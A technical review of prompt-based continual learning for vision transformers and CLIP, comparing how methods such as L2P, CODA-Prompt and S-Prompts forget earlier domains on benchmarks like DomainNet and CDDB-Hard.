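A prefix in one block changes the tokens that enter the next, and with them the next block's attention. Petrov and colleagues calculate the effect for two attention layers with nothing in between. If $H$ is the frozen matrix with which the second layer compares tokens, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, before scaling, becomes

$$(1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,o_i^{\top}Ho_j + a_j(1-a_i)\,o_i^{\top}Hv_p + a_i(1-a_j)\,v_p^{\top}Ho_j + a_ia_j\,v_p^{\top}Hv_p$$

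The first term is the original score, scaled down. Each of the middle two terms compares one image token with the prefix value, so they can make some patches more prominent than others. For example, the class token might attend more to the frame than to the wheel. But $H$ stays the same, whereas full fine-tuning can change how the layer compares any two tokens.

How much this matters depends on what the model learned in pre-training. Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while training a prefix reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to small numbers first, and a prefix could not reverse that.

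Prefixes worked much better when the model had already learned the skill in pre-training. A model pre-trained on a mixture of four tasks, with nothing in the input to show which one to do, got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a larger model, a prefix reached 93% on a task that combined two known skills, sorting a list and adding one to each number, but only 1% on a counting task unlike anything in pre-training. In a related test on the counting task, low-rank adaptation, which trains small corrections to the weight matrices, reached 92% with the same number of parameters as a prefix that scored 0%. The prefix therefore failed because of where its parameters were, not because it had too few.

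These are toy problems, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge, and large models have many more layers through which a prefix can act. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially altered the attention patterns of large language models and still performed badly. It attributes this more to the balance between prefix and input. A short prefix beside a long input may receive little attention, while a long prefix can draw attention away from the input. If every token in a ViT matched a query equally well, eight prompt tokens would get 8/205 of the attention, or about 4%. Training can raise that share by finding keys that match many queries, but the gradient that reaches a prefix vector through an image token is proportional to the attention the vector gets from that token.

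When the domain changes, how well a prompt works therefore depends largely on whether the frozen network already attends to the useful parts of the new images. If it attends to the wheels in a doodle but represents them slightly differently from photographed wheels, shifting the features may be enough. If it attends to the wrong strokes, the prompt has to correct the error indirectly, through later blocks.

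### Where the trainable numbers are

An eight-token prompt of width 768 has 8 × 768 = 6,144 parameters, about 0.007% of the 86 million in the backbone. The classification head is also trainable, so learning a new domain can overwrite it too. On DomainNet, a linear head has 345 × 768 weights and 345 biases, making it 43 times as large as the prompt.

| Benchmark | Numbers in a linear head | Head's share of all trained numbers, 8 prompt tokens at the input | Head's share, 8 prompt tokens in each of 12 blocks |
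|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 265,305 | 98% | 78% |
| Office-Home | 49,985 | 89% | 40% |
| CORe50 | 38,450 | 86% | 34% |
| CDDB-Hard | 1,538 | 20% | 2% |

Methods that store many prompts have more prompt parameters relative to the classification head. For ten tasks, DualPrompt adds roughly 475,000 parameters, or 0.55% of the model. Parameter count is also a poor measure of influence, since changing one prompt vector can affect every token in every later block. Still, on a benchmark with many classes, a method described as "training only a prompt" may have most of its trained parameters in the head.

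### The argument in four premises

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, brought prompts into continual learning with a method called L2P. They proposed to leave the backbone untouched, store what the model learns in prompts and let each image select the prompts it needs. Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *CODA-Prompt*, describe forgetting as a model overwriting what it knows, and credit prompts with strong protection because they leave the image encoder's parameters unmodified. Spelled out for domain-incremental learning, the case for prompts rests on four premises:

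1. Forgetting comes from overwriting weights that old domains rely on.
2. With a frozen backbone, training on a new domain overwrites nothing that the old domains rely on.
3. Frozen features and a few prompts are enough to learn each domain well.
4. The model can find the right prompt for an image without a domain label.

If all four are true, a model can learn each domain, keep what it learned and use it on unlabelled test images. Any one of the four can be false on its own, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

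The evidence so far supports premise 1, that overwriting causes forgetting, for networks that train all their weights. It would be refuted as a general account by a model that gets worse at an old domain even though every parameter it uses for that domain has stayed the same. This could happen in a method that keeps a separate prompt for each domain. After learning photographs, the model has one more prompt to choose from, and it may pick the photograph prompt for a clipart image that it used to classify correctly. Accuracy on clipart would fall, and the standard measure would count the drop as forgetting, though nothing had overwritten the clipart prompt. A simple check is to supply the domain labels at test time and see whether the lost accuracy comes back.

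Petrov and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind "won't lose pretrained skills". That is true of the frozen backbone, which returns to its original behaviour once the prompt is removed. But what the model learned from clipart is in the prompt and the head, so premise 2 holds only if later training doesn't change those either.

In the formula for a single training step, the gradient overlap between an old image $x$ and a new image $x'$ is a sum over all trainable parameters. Freezing the backbone removes its 86 million terms. If the domains share a prompt $p$ and a linear head, the overlap for the score $f_c$ of one class is still

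$$\nabla f_c(x)\cdot\nabla f_c(x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') + 1 + \nabla_p f_c(x)\cdot\nabla_p f_c(x')$$

The product of the two images' features $\phi$ comes from the head's weights, the 1 from its bias, and the last term from the prompt. None of these terms has to be small. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) derives conditions under which updating the prompts does not interfere with earlier tasks, and trains the prompts to meet them approximately. The conditions are needed because freezing the backbone does not by itself prevent this interference.

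To refute the premise that freezing the backbone prevents forgetting, an experiment would have to show that accuracy on an old domain falls while the backbone is frozen and recovers when the old prompt or head is restored. Restoring them one at a time would also show which caused the loss. Giving each domain its own prompt and head avoids this loss, because training on a new domain leaves the old ones unchanged.

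Premise 3 is that a prompt and head can learn a domain well enough in the first place, before any forgetting. To test this, one can train them on a single domain and compare their accuracy on that domain with that of a model that trains more of the network on the same images. Much lower accuracy with the prompt would refute the premise, even if the prompt never forgot anything. A comparison with a linear head alone is also useful, because equal accuracy would suggest that the prompt adds little to the pre-trained features.

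Jia and colleagues' results favour the premise, but the sorting and counting experiments are a reason not to take it for granted. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives another small example of the limits of prompting. A learned prefix could not turn a network pre-trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias into an optimal predictor for a mixture of just two coins. Prompts improved the network's predictions, but changing the weights gave more flexibility.

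**Finding the prompt.** In the model with four tasks, a prefix for one task cut accuracy on the other three from about 25% to 1% or less, even though the skills were still in the weights. A wrong prompt does less harm when the domains share their classes, so counting wrong choices is a poor test of premise 4. A better test is how much accuracy the model loses when it chooses the prompt itself instead of receiving the domain label, and a large loss would refute the premise.

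A method could avoid choosing among prompts by sharing one prompt across all domains, but training on each new domain would then change a prompt that the old ones need. "Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning" (L2P) found that a single shared prompt does lead to forgetting, which is one reason L2P uses a pool of prompts instead.

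## Prompts shared by all domains

L2P falls between using one prompt for all domains and using one for each. It keeps a pool of several prompts and picks a few of them for every image. If a model trains on doodles after clipart, the clipart prompts stay unchanged when the two domains use different prompts, but training can overwrite information needed for clipart when they share them.

### L2P step by step

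Wang and colleagues tested L2P on CORe50 with a pool of ten prompts. Each prompt consists of five vectors of width 768 and has a learned key of the same width, which makes 46,080 numbers in all. One training step on an image $x$ with label $y$ goes like this:

1. The frozen network processes the image without any prompt. The class token's final vector becomes the query $q(x)$.
2. L2P measures the cosine distance between the query and every key, $d(q,k) = 1 - \cos(q,k)$, and picks the five prompts whose keys are nearest.
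3. It puts the 25 vectors of those prompts in front of the image's 197 tokens and runs the frozen network again.
4. It averages the outputs at the 25 prompt positions, and the head turns this average, $\bar z(x)$, into class scores.
5. Gradient descent updates the five chosen prompts, their keys and the head.

The loss has one term for the classification and one for the keys:

$$L = \text{CE}\big(g(\bar z(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{5} d\big(q(x),\, k_{s_i}\big)$$

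Here CE is the cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), $g$ is the head, $s_1, \dots, s_5$ are the chosen prompts and $\lambda$ is 0.5. At test time L2P runs the first four steps and predicts the class with the highest score.

The classification term trains the prompts and the head but cannot train the keys, because picking the nearest five is a discrete choice with no gradient. Only the second term moves the keys, by pulling the chosen ones towards the query. A key therefore ends up near a group of images with similar frozen features, whether or not sharing a prompt helps to classify them.

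An image's query never changes, since no trainable parameter affects it. But training on a new domain may alter a prompt that images from earlier domains use, move the keys so that those images get other prompts, or alter the head. On CORe50 there were eight training domains, and a pool of ten prompts contains at most two sets of five with no prompt in common, so several domains had to share some prompts.

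L2P still did well there, reaching 78.3% without storing any images, compared with 75.5% for learning without forgetting and 74.8% for elastic weight consolidation. Joint training reached 82.2%. But the test used only held-out sessions, so the score does not measure forgetting.

### The single-prompt ablation

Wang and colleagues removed parts of L2P and measured forgetting directly on a sequence of five unrelated datasets: small photographs of objects, handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and letters. Each dataset brings new classes, so the test is one of class-incremental learning.

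| Version of L2P | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.1 | 4.6 |
| No penalty on popular prompts | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| No learned keys | 58.3 | 20.5 |
| A single prompt, no pool | 52.0 | 26.6 |

The bottom row is the evidence that one shared prompt forgets: the backbone was frozen, and the model still lost 26.6 points.

The second row is more surprising. The full method has an optional rule for when the boundaries between tasks are known. During training, the rule multiplies each key's distance by how often earlier tasks chose that prompt, so a new task tends to get unused prompts. Without this rule, the pool and its learned keys beat the single prompt by ten points, and the rule adds another nineteen. In this experiment, L2P picked four prompts from a pool of twenty, which is just enough for five tasks to have four each without sharing any.

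So most of the gain came from keeping the tasks' prompts separate, and only a third from selecting prompts freely for each image. This may not hold for domains that share the same classes, where a prompt trained on clipart bicycles could help with sketched ones. Still, it suggests that a pool protects old tasks mainly to the extent that tasks don't share its prompts.

### DualPrompt: one part shared, one part separate

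DualPrompt, by largely the same authors, builds the separation into its design, with a general prompt that every task trains and an expert prompt for each task. Wang and colleagues took the idea from a theory of human memory in which one brain system stores specific experiences separately while another slowly extracts what they have in common. They used validation data to search for the best blocks in which to insert each type of prompt. In the configuration that later papers adopted, the general prompt enters blocks 1 and 2 and the expert prompts enter blocks 3 to 5.

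During training the task is known, so the method uses only that task's expert prompt, and a new task cannot alter older ones. The method also moves the task's key closer to the queries of the task's images. At test time it picks the expert prompt whose key is nearest to the image's query.

However, the general prompt and the head keep changing. An expert prompt for clipart was trained on the tokens that reached block 3 at the time. Once later domains have changed the general prompt, the same clipart image produces different tokens at block 3, so the expert prompt receives inputs it was never trained on. Its effect can therefore change even though its values are frozen. It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy when domains change, because Wang and colleagues evaluated DualPrompt only on new classes.

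### CODA-Prompt: a weighted sum

Smith and colleagues objected to the way L2P and DualPrompt train their keys. Since the classification loss never reaches the keys, nothing corrects a key that selects an unhelpful prompt. CODA-Prompt replaces the hard choice with a weighted sum of $M$ prompts, which Smith and colleagues call components:

$$p(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m(x)\,P_m, \qquad \alpha_m(x) = \cos\big(q(x)\odot A_m,\; K_m\big)$$

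The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. Each component $P_m$ has a key $K_m$ and a vector $A_m$ that sets which entries of the query count when it is compared with the key. The weights vary smoothly with the keys, so the classification loss can train $P_m$, $K_m$ and $A_m$. The standard version has 100 components of eight vectors in each of the first five blocks.

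To limit forgetting, CODA-Prompt divides the components among the tasks. When a new task begins, it freezes the existing components, with their keys and $A$ vectors, and trains a new batch. Each weight depends on one key only, so the old weights stay as they were too. It might seem that an old image's prompt must then stay the same. But the sum also runs over the new components, and the prompt changes by

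$$\Delta p(x) = \sum_{m\ \text{new}} \alpha_m(x)\,P_m$$

DomainNet has six domains, so each gets about a sixth of the 100 components. Clipart comes first, and by the end of training, more than 80 of the components in a clipart image's prompt have been trained on other domains. These components affect the prompt unless their weights happen to be zero or cancel out.

Smith and colleagues saw this danger and added a penalty that pushes the components towards being at right angles to one another, and does the same for the keys and for the $A$ vectors. A new key at right angles to the old ones is less likely to match old images, but it still can, because an image's query can point partly along several keys at once.

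Their ablation on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes in mixed artistic styles that arrive in ten groups, indicates what each safeguard does. Without freezing, forgetting rose from 1.6 to 2.3 points. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 70.7% but forgetting rose only from 1.6 to 1.7 points, so in this setting the penalty mostly helped the model learn rather than prevent forgetting.

All of the tests by Smith and colleagues involve new classes, including the one closest to a change of domain. That test uses a version of ImageNet-R in which the model trains on each group of classes without eight of the fifteen styles, chosen at random. CODA-Prompt lost 2.6 points there.

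*PROL* (Ma'sum, Pratama and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in each of the three designs. Methods that use a pool can retrain a prompt that an earlier task relies on. Separate prompts can have keys so similar that the method picks the wrong prompt. Newly added components can interfere with the old ones. The paper argues for these weaknesses from how the methods work, and measurements on changing domains are needed to show how much they matter.

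### What happens on DomainNet

Oh and colleagues trained twelve existing methods and their own, Lamarck, with the same frozen ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet, the same data splits and domain order, 15 epochs per domain and five random seeds. Six of the twelve are shared-pool methods, which train one pool and one head on every domain in turn. The other six keep separate parameters for each domain.

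CODA-Prompt is one of the shared-pool methods, and most of the others are based on the same idea. OS-Prompt and OS-Prompt++ take the query from the prompted network, which avoids the extra pass. CPS-Prompt uses half as much memory as CODA-Prompt during training. UniPrompt-CL adds 100 prompts per domain and freezes the earlier ones. KA-Prompt is designed to make prompts from different domains easier to combine. The comparison does not include L2P or DualPrompt.

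| Method | DomainNet (%) | Office-Home (%) | CDDB-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt | 50.6 | 86.6 | 72.9 |
| OS-Prompt | 49.7 | 86.3 | 72.8 |
| OS-Prompt++ | 49.7 | 86.3 | 72.7 |
| CPS-Prompt | 50.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 |
| UniPrompt-CL | 47.6 | 87.0 | 76.1 |
| KA-Prompt | 50.6 | 85.9 | 75.0 |
| Joint linear probe | 64.1 | 87.0 | 80.6 |

These are final accuracies, with the prompt-free joint linear probe included for reference. The shared-pool methods come within about a point of the probe on Office-Home, but all of them end more than 13 points below it on DomainNet.

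The shared-pool methods end with low accuracy because they forget earlier domains, not because they learn them poorly. Right after training on each DomainNet domain, CODA-Prompt averaged 71.3% and the other five shared-pool methods averaged between 68.4% and 71.2%. The six methods with separate parameters averaged between 64.2% and 71.0%. After training on all the domains, however, the best shared-pool method was eight points below the weakest method with separate parameters.

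CODA-Prompt's average drop of 20.7 points understates its forgetting because it includes sketches, the last domain, which the model had no chance to forget. The average drop over the five earlier domains is 24.9 points. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 21.2% on doodles and from 45.0% to 24.4% on infographics, together more than half of the total drop. The other three domains lost about 19 points on average.

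The model trained on five more domains after clipart and only two, photographs and sketches, after doodles, yet it lost more than twice as much accuracy on doodles as on clipart. As in the experiment by Kong and colleagues, training order alone does not explain which domains lose the most accuracy. Doodles are unlike the other domains in DomainNet, and what helps on photographs seems to help very little on them. In Lamarck, which keeps separate parameters per domain, no other domain's parameters classified more than 17% of the doodles correctly. CODA-Prompt did not do much better, at 21.2%, though it had trained on doodles two stages earlier.

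CDDB-Hard has a similar pattern. CODA-Prompt's accuracy over the domains seen so far averaged about 90.6% across the first four stages (calculated from its average incremental accuracy of 87.0% and its final accuracy) and was 72.9% after the fifth. It scored 86.7% on the newest source of fakes and between 64% and 76% on the four older ones, although the newest has only 33 test images.

### Which premise fails

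Premise 2 is false for shared-pool methods, because training on a new domain lowers accuracy on the old ones even though the backbone never changes. Restoring all the prompts, keys and head weights to their state just after the doodle stage would give exactly the network that scored 68.4% on doodles, so the drop in accuracy must come from the parameters that later training added or changed.

Forgetting need not come from changes to old prompts, though. CODA-Prompt and UniPrompt-CL both freeze theirs, and UniPrompt-CL has the lowest final accuracy of all the methods on DomainNet. In CODA-Prompt, new components still join an old image's prompt, and training on later domains changes the head. The accuracies do not show how much each change contributes to the loss.

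The head also helps explain why the same method forgot so little in earlier tests. Smith and colleagues also ran CODA-Prompt on DomainNet, but they split it into five groups of 69 classes and measured only 3.5 points of forgetting. Each group contained new classes, so it had its own weights in the head. During training, they set the scores of all earlier classes to minus infinity so that no gradient reached the old weights, a step they call crucial. This step can't be used in domain-incremental learning, because a photographed bicycle and a doodled one use the same "bicycle" weights, which the method has to train again.

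The exact numbers are uncertain because Oh and colleagues tuned no method's learning rate on these splits and tried only one order of the DomainNet domains. They also ran CODA-Prompt with its right-angle penalty weighted at zero, as in the released script, although Smith and colleagues describe a weight of 0.1. The penalty might have kept some of the later components away from old images. But it barely affected forgetting on ImageNet-R, and six methods with different safeguards ended within about three points of one another, so changing this penalty's weight is unlikely to close a gap of 20 points.

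### Prompts that do not line up

One proposed explanation is that prompts from different domains are incompatible. *Componential Prompt-Knowledge Alignment for Domain Incremental Learning* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts from C-Prompt, a method that trains a set of prompts for each domain. For each image, C-Prompt picks the prompts from any domain whose keys best match the image and averages them position by position.

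Suppose the clipart prompt's first vector brings out wheels and its second brings out frames, while the sketch prompt's vectors do the reverse. Averaging the two prompts then mixes wheels with frames in both positions. Either prompt would work equally well on its own with its vectors in any order, because attention does not depend on the order of prompt vectors. The order matters once the prompts are averaged, and nothing in separate training makes it the same for both.

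To test this, Xu and colleagues trained C-Prompt on DomainNet and shuffled the positions within the prompts of different domains before averaging them. Accuracy rose and fell across three random shuffles, which they take as a sign that the learned order is far from the best one. The test shows that order matters. But they measured accuracy on the last domain, which no later training could have harmed, so the results are evidence about how well prompts combine and not directly about forgetting.

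Their repair, KA-Prompt, has two parts. Before training on a new domain, it copies a selection of old prompts as the starting point for the new ones, so that the positions begin in agreement. It chooses them greedily. Each old prompt $i$ has a similarity $S_{ij}$ to each new image $j$, and the method repeatedly adds the prompt with the largest

$$H_i = \sum_j \max\big(S_{ij} - c_j,\; 0\big)$$

where $c_j$ is the best similarity that the prompts chosen so far have to image $j$. This favours prompts that suit new images which the earlier choices served badly. The most useful old prompts may come from several domains, since some clipart looks like photographs and some looks like doodles. During training, an extra loss then keeps the new prompts in line with the old prompts that best match each image.

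Most of this work does not test changing domains, but Xu and colleagues tested KA-Prompt on four domain-incremental benchmarks and report large gains over earlier methods. The gains mostly disappear under the common protocol of Oh and colleagues. KA-Prompt ties with CODA-Prompt on DomainNet at 50.6%, trails it slightly on Office-Home and leads by two points on CDDB-Hard. Its accuracy on the DomainNet domains averaged at least 68.4% when it learned them, so it lost at least 17.8 points by the end. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from settings, since Oh and colleagues fixed the number and length of the prompts for all methods. Correcting misalignment left most of the forgetting in place, though the misalignment may well be real and worth correcting.

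### Drift in what a prompt contributes

Bui, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters*, return to a single prompt for all tasks and argue that only its contribution to attention on old images has to stay the same. Freezing the prompt would guarantee this, but is stricter than necessary. For instance, a prompt key can move along any direction that the queries of old images don't use without changing the attention it gets from them, just as the weights in the two-weight example could move along (1, −1).

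Their method, TEA-Prompt, uses prefixes: 25 key and value pairs per attention head in the first six blocks. For a query $q$, pair $m$ contributes

$$a_m(q) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_1}{\sqrt d}, \dots, \frac{q\cdot k_{25}}{\sqrt d}\right)_{\!m} v_m$$

where the softmax turns the 25 scores into weights that sum to one. After each task, TEA-Prompt saves a copy of the prompt and, for each class, the mean and variance of the queries, but no images. While it trains on the next task, it draws artificial queries from those statistics and penalises the change in every pair's contribution:

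$$L_{\text{anchor}} \propto \sum_{q}\sum_{m} \gamma_m(q)\,\big\| a_m^{\text{new}}(q) - a_m^{\text{old}}(q) \big\|^2$$

The factor $\gamma_m(q)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is large if the pair was previously relevant to that query. Pairs that mattered little to old classes can still change.

The penalty doesn't cover everything the prompt does, because its softmax includes the prompt's own pairs but not the image tokens. If training adds the same vector to all 25 keys, the weights among them stay the same and the penalty is zero, but the prompt as a whole may draw more attention away from the image.

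Bui and colleagues added the parts of TEA-Prompt one at a time on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 classes that they split into ten groups:

| Version | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | 83.4 | 6.5 |
| + relevance weights in the attention | 86.7 | 5.3 |
| + rebalancing of the head | 88.7 | 3.7 |
| + longer training on the first task | 89.3 | 3.7 |
| + anchoring loss | 90.6 | 2.7 |

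The anchoring loss reduces forgetting by one point, and rebalancing the head, a step borrowed from earlier work, reduces it by 1.6 points. These amounts depend on the order in which the parts were added. Still, drift in attention accounts for only part of the forgetting, even on this benchmark, where there is little forgetting to begin with.

A second experiment supports the idea behind the relevance weights. Forgetting rose from 2.7 to 3.2 points when all pairs had equal weights. Reversing the weights, so that the penalty held the irrelevant pairs in place and let the relevant ones drift, raised forgetting to 4.6 points, which was worse than with no anchoring loss.

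The paper's three benchmarks all add new classes, and none changes the domain while keeping the classes. TEA-Prompt would need some adaptation for DomainNet. It keeps one set of statistics per class, which works because each class appears in only one task. With shared classes, it would need a set for every class in every domain, or 2,070 for DomainNet. At the paper's settings, these would take up about 76 megabytes, a little over a fifth of the size of the backbone. Rebalancing the head would need the same change. Anchoring would plausibly help more on DomainNet, where far more accuracy can be lost, but the published experiments don't test this.

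### How much the pool selects

All of these pools rest on the assumption that different images get different prompts. Oh and colleagues checked this in a reduced version of Lamarck that has only prompts and a head for each domain. Each of its first five blocks has 100 prompts, and the retrieval weight of prompt $k$ is

$$w_k(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(q, K_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{100}\exp\big(\cos(q, K_j)\big)}$$

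They recorded these weights for up to 256 validation images from every domain. The largest weight averaged between 0.011 and 0.021, depending on the block and the benchmark, while completely even weights would be 0.01 each. The weights were also nearly the same from one image to the next, so the network in effect used one fixed prompt per block. Turning the average weights into those of a particular image meant shifting less than 1% of the total weight on average, and at most 2% for any image.

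Part of this follows from the design. Each block uses the class token it receives as its query. In the first block, the class token has not yet attended to the image, so the query and the resulting weights are the same for every image. OS-Prompt, from which Lamarck takes its query, has the same property.

The formula also keeps the weights from concentrating on one prompt. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than about 7.4 times another. Even if a query matched one of 100 keys perfectly and pointed in the opposite direction from the other 99, the matching prompt would get only 7% of the weight.

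Oh and colleagues therefore tried a version that can choose sharply between prompts. It takes its query from the final features of the unprompted network and divides the cosine similarities by a small number, which exaggerates the differences between them. Retrieval then depended on the image, but this brought no measurable benefit on Office-Home, where accuracy changed by at most 0.15 points.

Near-uniform retrieval in Lamarck does not show that the best-known methods, L2P and CODA-Prompt, also retrieve uniformly. Their formulas are different. L2P selects only a few prompts, and CODA-Prompt uses the cosines directly, without forcing the weights to sum to one. The Lamarck weights also come from a method that picks a domain for each image before looking up prompts, so retrieval does not have to differ between doodles and photographs. They were computed from the last domain's parameters only,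 with one random seed per benchmark, and Office-Home is the benchmark on which shared pools do the least harm.

The evidence on shared pools is less direct and depends on how different the tasks are. Wang and colleagues plotted which prompts L2P chose. The CIFAR-100 tasks shared nearly all of their prompts, while the five unrelated datasets shared far fewer, partly because L2P penalized frequently chosen prompts there. Sharing seems to do little harm on CIFAR-100. Bui and colleagues found that L2P reached 83.9% accuracy on it with 7.4 points of forgetting, about the same as their plain single prompt, which reached 83.4% with 6.5 points. The comparison is rough because the single prompt had the advantage of entering six blocks, but it gives no sign that the pool reduced forgetting.

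On the unrelated datasets, by contrast, replacing the learned keys with the averages of the prompts' own vectors lowered L2P's accuracy by 23 points. Selection mattered there because it kept very different tasks from using each other's prompts. DomainNet's doodles and photographs may be closer to those unrelated datasets than to CIFAR-100. If so, it is simpler to give each domain its own prompt from the start, as S-Prompts does, than to rely on a pool to separate them.

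## A separate prompt for each domain

S-Prompts trains a new prompt and a new head on each domain, then freezes both permanently. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind L2P, argue that when domains share parameters, improving performance on one reduces it on another. New knowledge enters the same feature space as the old, which makes classes from different domains harder to separate. If domains share no parameters, each can have the prompt that suits it best.

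"Tug-of-war" somewhat overstates the conflict, because when two domains' gradients point in similar directions, training on one also improves performance on the other. Using a separate prompt for each domain removes this benefit along with the interference, and later papers disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

### Training and testing

The simpler of the two versions of S-Prompts uses a frozen ViT and handles each domain in three steps:

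1. It adds ten new prompt vectors to the input sequence and a new linear head on top, and trains both with the ordinary classification loss.
2. It runs the domain's training images through the frozen network again without any prompt and records their features.
3. It groups these features into five clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each feature to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its features. It keeps the five centres and no images.

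The method extracts a test image's features without a prompt and measures their distance to every stored centre. It then runs the image through the network again with the prompt and head of the nearest centre's domain. After six DomainNet domains, it has 30 centres to compare.

The other version replaces the ViT with CLIP, a pair of networks that other researchers had trained on an enormous number of images with captions. One network turns images into vectors and the other does the same for text, so that an image lands close to its own caption. Here each domain gets two prompts: ten vectors for the image network and sixteen for the text network, which go in front of every class name. If $f(x)$ is the image's vector and $g(t_j)$ the vector for the text prompt followed by the name of class $j$, the probability of class $j$ is

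$$p(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g(t_j))\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g(t_k))\big)}$$

The text vectors serve as the classification head. Since the class names are the same in every domain, the method only has to store a new text prompt for each new domain, however many classes there are.

### The results of 2022

Wang and colleagues reported these results on CDDB-Hard, for methods that keep no old images:

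| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 50.6 | 42.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | 60.9 | 13.5 |
| L2P | 61.3 | 9.2 |
| S-Prompts, image only | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| S-Prompts, CLIP | 88.7 | 0.7 |

Elastic weight consolidation ended at chance level. The CLIP version even beat the best method that stored 50 images per class, which reached 86.2%.

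These 2022 figures are now mainly of historical interest because they make the image-only version look much weaker than it can be. When Oh and colleagues retrained it with their own splits and settings, it scored 85.6% on CDDB-Hard and 65.8% on DomainNet, 11 and 15 points higher than in the original paper. Its forgetting remained low.

### The gain from CLIP and the gain from independence

The jump from L2P to the CLIP version combines two changes, a different pre-trained network and separate prompts. Wang and colleagues also ran CLIP with prompts that all domains share, so the two changes can be pulled apart:

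| Benchmark | ViT, shared (L2P) (%) | ViT, separate (%) | CLIP, shared (%) | CLIP, separate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDDB-Hard | 61.3 | 74.5 | 64.9 | 88.7 |
| CORe50 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| DomainNet | 40.2 | 50.6 | 56.8 | 67.8 |

On DomainNet, separate prompts add about 11 points with either network, and CLIP adds about 17 points whether or not the prompts are shared, so CLIP accounts for more of the overall improvement. CLIP also contributes more than separate prompts on CORe50, but both gains are smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to how similar the CORe50 domains are, since they were all filmed with one sensor against different backgrounds.

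On CDDB-Hard, by contrast, CLIP adds less than 4 points with shared prompts but 14 with separate ones. Without any training, CLIP scores 49.5% on this benchmark, so it has no prior knowledge of fakes to draw on. The gain seems to come from having a text prompt for each source of fakes, as the ablations below also suggest.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of sharing prompts, because L2P also shares a head and chooses prompts differently from the image-only version. But independence helps in all six comparisons.

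### Removing the separate parts

The ablations on CDDB-Hard show which parts must be separate for each domain. Wang and colleagues describe the variants only as having a fixed "length" or fixed "weights". The forgetting figures are consistent with the fixed-length variants retraining one component on every domain and the fixed-weights variants training it once and then freezing it.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
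|---|---|---|
| Image only: one head, retrained | 52.1 | 28.9 |
| Image only: one head, left alone | 72.1 | 0.9 |
| Image only: full method | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| CLIP: one text prompt, retrained | 52.8 | 29.1 |
| CLIP: one text prompt, left alone | 72.3 | 1.0 |
| CLIP: one image and one text prompt, retrained | 64.9 | 12.7 |
| CLIP: full method | 88.7 | 0.7 |

Separate prompts don't prevent forgetting if the domains share a head that keeps training. The image-only version then falls almost to chance, with 29 points of forgetting, although every old prompt is intact. With CLIP, using separate image prompts with a shared text prompt does worse than sharing both. A likely reason is that the model combines an old image prompt with a text prompt that has since adapted to the features from a newer image prompt. When both are shared, they come from the same stage of training.

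Freezing the head after the first domain lowers the image-only version's score by only 2.4 points. Each new prompt can apparently learn to produce features that suit the old head, at least with only two classes. Keeping the text prompt fixed in the CLIP version lowers its score by 16.4 points to 72.3%, slightly below the plain ViT version. Most of CLIP's advantage on this benchmark therefore depends on the separate text prompts.

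### Better than joint training?

The CLIP version beat its jointly trained counterpart on DomainNet, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the large differences between domains. The image-only version is evidence against that as a full explanation, because it was trained on the same domains and scored 50.6%, against 63.2% for joint training. The jointly trained CLIP model also looks surprisingly weak. Replacing the ViT with CLIP improved the separately trained model by 17 points but the jointly trained one by less than a point. Perhaps one pair of short prompts was too little for six domains at once. If so, the result reflects the number of trainable parameters in each model more than the merits of learning in sequence.

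### How the system forgets when its experts do not

The prompt and head for one domain together form an expert. Freezing an expert prevents forgetting within it, but each new domain adds five centres to the comparison used to choose an expert, so the model may choose a different one for an image from an earlier domain.

The old centres never move, so an old image either keeps its expert or switches to the newest one. Suppose that a share $m$ of the test images from domain $j$ switch at stage $t$. The accuracy on that domain changes by

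$$a_{t,j} - a_{t-1,j} = m\,(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})$$

where $u_{\text{new}}$ and $u_{\text{old}}$ are the accuracies of the new expert and the previous choice on the images that switch. All forgetting in S-Prompts has this form.

The stage-by-stage accuracies of the CLIP version on CDDB-Hard show the effect, and the bottom row gives the accuracy when the model receives the domain label:

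| After training on | GauGAN (%) | BigGAN (%) | WildDeepfake (%) | WhichFaceIsReal (%) | SAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauGAN | 99.85 | – | – | – | – |
| BigGAN | 99.90 | 98.88 | – | – | – |
| WildDeepfake | 99.90 | 98.75 | 82.16 | – | – |
| WhichFaceIsReal | 99.85 | 98.50 | 82.06 | 96.25 | – |
| SAN | 99.30 | 96.75 | 82.06 | 96.25 | 68.89 |
| All five, with domain labels | 99.85 | 99.50 | 82.21 | 96.50 | 85.56 |

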